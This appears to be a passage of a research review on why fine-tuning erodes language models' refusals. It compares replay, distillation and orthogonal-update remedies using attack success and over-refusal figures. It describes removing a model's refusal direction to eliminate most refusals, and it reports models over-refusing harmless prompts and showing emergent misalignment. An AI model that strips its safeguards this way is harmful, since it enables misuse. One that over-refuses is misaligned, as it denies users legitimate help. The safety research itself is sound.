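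The models retained the new skills much better than refusal. Scores on the two earlier tasks fell by no more than 2.3 points on average from their peaks. The gap may reflect a loss specific to safety, since the models had learned those tasks only recently and from modest amounts of data. It may also reflect the amount of later training, which was three rounds for refusal and one or two for the new skills. The measures also differ, because a summary can get slightly worse while a refusal tends to disappear all at once.

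### New safety training or retention

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then added 500 replay examples to each task: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. They switched the supervised and distillation terms on and off separately. The table shows averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench that the model refused.

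| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With supervised examples | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The difference between retaining old safety behavior and learning new behavior is clear in Mistral because the model was rather unsafe to begin with. Its attack success rate was 52.1% at the start and 69.6% after training on the new tasks alone. A method that only retained old behavior could at best have brought the rate back to 52.1%. Supervised examples cut it to 51.1 points below the starting rate and raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Retention could therefore explain only about a quarter of the improvement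 over training on the new tasks alone. The rest came from new safety training, which taught Mistral to refuse requests that it used to answer.

Distillation changed Mistral much less and nearly preserved its original behavior. Its attack success rate ended 5.4 points below the starting level, and its over-refusal rate ended 5.1 points above. The researchers had kept only harmful prompts that the starting model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and they took the teacher's logits along the supplied safe answers. The distillation data therefore used prompts that the teacher had handled well, which may explain the small drop in attack success.

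Retaining a model's old behavior also retains its mistakes. Llama's rate of over-refusal fell from 72.4% to 11.1% after fine-tuning on the new tasks alone, but with distillation it was 74.9%. Fine-tuning alone had therefore weakened Llama's refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If it had undone only the rule against helping with harm, the mistaken refusals should have been less affected, unless they came from the same rule.

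The two remedies are much harder to tell apart by Llama's attack success rates. The starting rate was only 5.8%, so the rate ended low both with the method that retained old refusals and with the one that taught new ones. Anyone who tests a remedy only on a very safe model could easily mistake new training for retention.

Several checks support the main contrast. Using the replay procedure on the new tasks with its loss terms switched off changed average attack success by at most 3.3 points. The pattern also held across three random seeds in one task order, and in a single order with Gemma-2-9B. Performance on the new tasks was similar with and without replay, so the models could learn them without losing refusal.

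The content of the replay data mattered too. When the team used both terms and replayed equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Mistral's over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. This makes sense if the examples teach a new balance between refusing and helping.

### The refusal direction under replay

The same study tracked the refusal direction, which the researchers calculated by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They compared each fine-tuned model's direction with the starting model's:

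| Training | Mistral, cosine with starting direction | Mistral, attack success | Llama, cosine with starting direction | Llama, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| With supervised examples | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| With distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |

In Mistral, the direction rotated about equally far under the most harmful treatment and the safest one, so a developer who measured only this rotation could not have told them apart. That developer would have preferred distillation, which left the model answering almost half of the harmful requests.

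The researchers also removed each model's current refusal direction from its activations. In Llama, this eliminated 69% of refusals before fine-tuning and 71% after fine-tuning with distillation, but only 6% after fine-tuning with supervised examples. In the last case, refusals apparently no longer depended on that direction, which is further evidence that the supervised examples had taught Llama something new. The test used one layer and 60 prompts, so refusal may have depended on a different direction or layer.

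The refusal direction can still be useful despite these results. In *RefusalGuard*, models trained on school mathematics stayed much safer when the method preserved the structure of refusal in their activations than when they were trained with ordinary LoRA. Preserving that structure may protect the refusals a model already has, even though a model can also become safe without it.

### The argument from shared remedies

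Researchers on forgetting replay old tasks and project away gradients that conflict with them, and safety researchers similarly mix in refusals and project away gradients that conflict with safety. One argument from 2026 is that the two groups are probably studying the same phenomenon, in which new training interferes with old learning whatever its content, and that tools from either field should therefore work in the other.

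In a toy experiment accompanying the argument, a small transformer learned an ordinary capability and a refusal behavior, then trained on an unrelated task. Across three random seeds, the ordinary capability fell below 90% accuracy within 10 to 20 steps, while refusal lasted 210, 300 and 2,000 steps. The gap between the model's scores for refusing and complying shrank smoothly in all three runs, even though refusal failed at very different times.

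The ordinary capability failed before refusal did, which is the opposite of what targeted reversal predicts. But the two behaviors were not matched, because the gradient for the ordinary capability was about 300 times as large as the one for refusal, making refusal much harder to disturb. The model was also tiny and had a hand-built refusal rule, whereas refusal in real assistants often depends heavily on the first few words. Most importantly, the experiment tested ways to detect the damage, not remedies, so it provides little evidence about whether shared remedies imply a shared cause.

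The argument is right that tools can transfer, as Alssum and colleagues had already found, but a shared remedy doesn't establish a shared mechanism. In the earlier example, a model refuses when $x + y$ is at least 0.5, reversal lowers $x$, and interference lowers $y$. Replaying refusals raises the total in either case, so its success doesn't favor either explanation.

Replay works even when a model has little or no safety behavior to forget. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, apparently the pretrained version, on 20,000 Alpaca examples. Its harmfulness score was 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding 150 random safety examples lowered the score to 1.48, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 0.57. With more examples, the model also refused more harmless requests. When the team increased the safety examples from 50 to 100, the pretrained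 Llama 3 became safer in the same way as its instruction-tuned version. Pham and colleagues describe the method as preventing forgetting, but a pretrained model can only be learning safe behavior from the added examples.

Remedies that limit how much a model changes overall have a different weakness, because they can preserve safety by keeping the model from learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, penalized a model for departing from its original predictions. The penalty greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped. The model scored at most 1% on this task, compared with 30% to 38% under ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so its effect on learning depends on how far the new task departs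 from what the model already does.

The remedies also don't always protect both safety and other skills. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* tested O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for successive tasks at right angles to each other, on a sequence of four tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, O-LoRA lowered the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 16.5%, but the average drop on earlier tasks grew from 1.7 to 11.4 points. In Qwen3-4B, it improved both measures. Elastic weight consolidation lowered attack success from 36.7% to 17.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. These averages are rough because attack success varied widely between training stages.

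Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, found less benefit from O-LoRA. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code, its safety score was 43.6 with ordinary LoRA, 48.7 with O-LoRA and 64.8 when they mixed in 10% safety data. The starting score of 91.4 is somewhat suspect, because it averages three tests and the model would have needed at least 74% on a test of truthfulness even with perfect results on the other two.

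Mixed results like these mean that similar remedies are weak evidence about the cause. They don't refute a shared mechanism, since one remedy can work better for some skills than for others.

### A remedy that could tell the accounts apart

A remedy that contains no refusals would be more informative. Researchers could fine-tune a model on school mathematics while replaying only harmless conversations from post-training, then test whether the model still refuses to explain how to forge a prescription.

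| | Refusal after replaying only harmless conversations |
|---|---|
| **Catastrophic forgetting** | Survives to the extent that it shares protected weights with those conversations |
| **Targeted reversal** | Declines about as much as without replay, or more if the conversations reward compliance |
| **General reversion** | Survives along with instruction following and chat style |

The closest existing experiment concerns emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful advice and added answers to harmless requests, equal in number to 5% of the harmful examples. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.8% to 4.4% with bad medical advice and from 25.3% to 2.3% with bad legal advice. The model still learned to give the bad advice. Using answers written by the original model worked about as well, with rates of 4.9% for medical advice and 1.3% for legal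 advice. So did a selected set from which the team had filtered out refusals, with rates of 1.5% and 0.8%.

Training on examples of ordinary good behavior therefore protected much more than the particular answers in the data, as general reversion predicts. But the harmless examples may also have taught the model to confine its bad advice to one subject, and that effect wouldn't require any pull toward pretraining. Each figure comes from a single run, and the team measured misalignment rather than refusal. Blocking the reversion direction, as described earlier, also protected safety, without any replay of refusals.

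A version of the experiment for refusal would need several controls. The starting model should write the replayed answers itself, because answers from another source could teach it new behavior. The replayed conversations should exclude both harmful and borderline requests. Another copy of the model should train on as many extra math problems as there are replayed conversations, to rule out the amount of data as the cause of any benefit. The researchers should compare the copies at equal gains in mathematics.

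Forgetting and general reversion could still give the same result if refusal shares many weights with ordinary conversation. To tell them apart, researchers could replay one narrow skill at a time, such as summarizing, writing tables or keeping to a word limit. If general reversion is the cause, replaying any of these skills should protect refusal to some degree, provided it keeps the model near its post-trained state. If forgetting is the cause, the protection should vary with how much each skill overlaps with refusal, which researchers could estimate from the gradients before fine-tuning.
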